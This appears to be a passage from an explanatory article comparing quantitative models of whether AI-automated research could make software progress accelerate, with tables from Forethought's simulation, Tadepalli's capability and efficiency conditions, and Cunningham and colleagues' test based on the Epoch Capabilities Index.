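When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as many researcher-years. With no duplicated work, its duration therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2. If λ is below 1, extra researchers help less, and for a given r ideas also get harder to find more slowly. Both effects shrink in proportion, so

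time for the next doubling = time for this one × 2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows three doublings in the running example. Rows with the same λ have the same first doubling time, so they differ only in how much later doublings speed up or slow down.

| λ | r | First doubling | Second | Third | All three |
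|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 month | 1.15 | 1.33 | 3.5 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 1 | 1 | 3 months |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1 month | 0.86 | 0.73 | 2.6 months |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.7 months | 3.0 | 3.2 | 8.9 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 months | 2.7 | 2.7 | 8.2 months |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 2.7 months | 2.5 | 2.4 | 7.6 months |

Whether progress accelerates makes surprisingly little difference over three doublings. With λ at 1, the gap between the slowing case and the accelerating one is less than a month. Human researchers would have needed about 23 months for the same three doublings, so nearly all of the gain comes from the sudden increase in the workforce. (In the full projection, a lower r also makes the first doubling longer. With λ at 1, it takes about 2.5 months at an r of 0.83 and 1.6 months at an r of 1.)

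Software progress that starts fast can also stay fast for years without accelerating. In the top row, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, but software would still double 15 times before a doubling took longer than the 7.6 months that people needed. That would take about four years and make software more than 30,000 times as efficient, provided r stayed at 0.83 and software had that much room to improve.

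Over a longer period, acceleration matters much more. If r stayed at 1.29 forever, the doubling times would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven months with λ at 1, or just over three years with λ at 0.5. Software can't improve without limit, so r has to fall before then.

These calculations assume that the company keeps the workforce constant until each doubling is complete. If it used every improvement immediately, the first doubling in the accelerating case would take about three weeks instead of a month. A company could plausibly apply faster code or better prompts right away to a model it already has, but some other improvements require training a new model from scratch, which can take months.

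Davidson argued in his talk that AI researchers could avoid much of this delay by giving up some of their efficiency gains. If they had made training 10,000 times as efficient, the company could train the next model for one month instead of three and still keep a gain of about 3,300 times. He also pointed out that fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

People may be harder to speed up. If managers spent two weeks reviewing each new system before putting it to work, a one-month doubling would take six weeks, and later doublings would take at least two weeks no matter how many AI researchers the company had.

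### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 forecast for Forethought applies a formula of this kind many thousands of times, with different inputs each time. It starts when AI has fully automated research at one company, and it holds computing power constant from then on. There are four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
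| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (takes the place of λ in the formula) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The median effect of extra labour, 0.3, is Forethought's λ of 0.6 multiplied by the half weight that labour has in research.

Forethought assumes that software had been doubling every three months before AGI, much faster than in the running example. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shortens that to six months to allow for post-training. It then halves this to three months because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and it considers that gain worth about as much as the gain from running more copies.

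At the median speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. With the other inputs also at their medians, the second takes only about 3% less time. So in Forethought's central case, as in the running example, progress is fast mainly because of the initial speed-up.

Forethought reports how often the simulation compresses several years of AI progress into a short period. "Progress" here includes gains from more computing power, which Forethought estimates account for about half of recent progress, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the model behind the first ChatGPT.

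| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the main result to 60% and warns that at most one digit of these numbers is meaningful.

A simple check shows how much the result depends on the initial speed-up. To fit six years of software progress into one year, software has to improve six times as fast as before, on average. In Forethought's distribution, the initial speed-up is at least six in about 60% of cases, so a model with no later acceleration or slowing would give almost the same answer. For ten years of progress in one, the speed-up has to be at least 20, which happens in about 17% of cases. The close match is partly luck, because acceleration raises these chances while the limits on software lower them.

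Acceleration has a clearer effect on short bursts of progress. The initial speed-up alone would give about a 21% chance of three years of progress in four months, and no chance of ten years in that time. With acceleration included, the simulation gives chances of 41% and 12%.

The speed-up of 2 to 32 times is therefore the first thing to question about the headline figure. Forethought chose a median of 8, although several of its methods gave between 10 and 28. It thought those methods might overestimate the speed-up, because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. The evidence for all these numbers is thin, and much of it comes from asking a few researchers to imagine a workforce that doesn't exist yet.

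Two variants of the model give similar results for the chance of three years of progress in one year. In the first, training has to get shorter as progress speeds up, which uses up some of the software gains. For example, a doubling of the pace that would otherwise take five software doublings takes six. This change hardly affects any of the results. The second variant brings in AI help gradually over five years before full automation. It raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, but it also uses a higher r and starts further from the limits of software.

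All versions leave out deliberate slowdowns. Forethought assumes that nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems have done, check that they are safe or get legal advice. It also leaves out any growth in computing power after AGI, which would make progress faster.

### When AI can do only part of the research

Forethought's simulation begins once AI can do everything a human researcher can. Tadepalli instead asks whether progress could accelerate while people still do some of the work. His model divides AI research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. He concludes that both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate, because neither can make up for the other.

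If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. In the model, research can never exceed

human research alone × (1 − capability)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is now how easily one research task can substitute for another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, an unlimited number of copies could raise research output at most about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

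If AI improves only in capability, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. A company with 1,000 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 2,000 can do at most 3,000 researchers' work, even if AI can do nearly every task. It can run more AI researchers on the same chips only if the AI becomes more efficient.

Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year by research staff growth of 0.86, which gives 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average. Using only his estimate for the cost of running models would give 1.36, and using only the three training estimates would give about 0.78, so whether the result is above 1 depends on how he weights the sources.

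For capability, he starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI system completes half the time. The calculation has four steps:

- Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, or 1.93 log points a year.
- Software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and more computing power for the rest.
- Each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli gets this from how METR's tasks divide between short and long ones.
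- Because tasks substitute poorly for one another, removing a human bottleneck raises the limit on research by more than its share of the work.

Dividing by the growth of research staff gives a return of 3.45, far above 1, but this depends on very few long tasks. The 60% comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects often last months. The return falls to about 1.4 if Tadepalli includes tasks of one hour or more, or if tasks can't substitute for one another at all. With both changes, it falls to about 0.5.

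Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

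He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on ranges he chose to span the evidence, and the data are too noisy and too old to support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the remaining 31% comes from combinations of inputs. Software never accelerates by itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth.

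The same range greatly affects dates. If the first doubling after AGI takes a month and λ is 1, the third takes about 0.9 months with an efficiency return of 1.07. It takes more than five months at the low end of the 95% interval and less than two weeks at the high end.

That calculation uses the model for something it wasn't designed for. In Tadepalli's equations there is always some research that only people can do, and he warns against using them to study full automation. If AI could do every task, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving only the efficiency condition, which holds in 56% of the simulations. The model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration.

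### A test for today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration, and they use the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how capable AI is. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. They set it at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year. From the historical link between training compute and the index, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort to keep progress from slowing. That is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic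 would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than 15% more productive.

They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points.

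The 9% is probably an overestimate, because the fourfold figure is likely too high and covers only people's work. If people account for a third of research spending, total effort would rise only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, but the 3% estimate still wouldn't. Like Tadepalli's simulations, the test depends heavily on how fast software has been improving.

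Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, and an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. As a hypothetical example, if the last four points had doubled productivity, the gain would already be about 19% per point.

Some newer evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a report in which METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Outsiders can't check this because METR relied on data that aren't public and on Anthropic's own capability index. The same post cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has needed more research spending than the last. Both findings could be right, because AI can make research faster without making each new round of progress faster than the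 one before.

### Why the test and the projection can disagree

A company could fail this test today and still see software progress accelerate after AGI, because AI labour would make up a much larger share of its research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, each index point raises the value of AI labour by 16% to 35% (0.15 to 0.3 log points), and the gain in research effort is that rise multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending.

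If AI labour has a 10% share, each index point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, far below the threshold. If AI labour were the only input, the gain would be 0.15 to 0.3 log points, about at the threshold or well above it. But if experiments took half the budget even after AGI, the gain would be half as large and reach the threshold only at the top of the range. So the test result could change after AGI even if the returns to research hadn't, and it would depend largely on how much research still needed chips for experiments.

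The returns might also change, and a fall in r before AGI would raise the threshold. A company in a short period of rapid growth might pass the test only temporarily.

The test also doesn't measure how fast progress is. In the running example with an r of 0.83, the company would fail the test on the day AGI arrived, because each doubling would take longer than the one before. But its AI workforce would still double software efficiency three times in the first few months.
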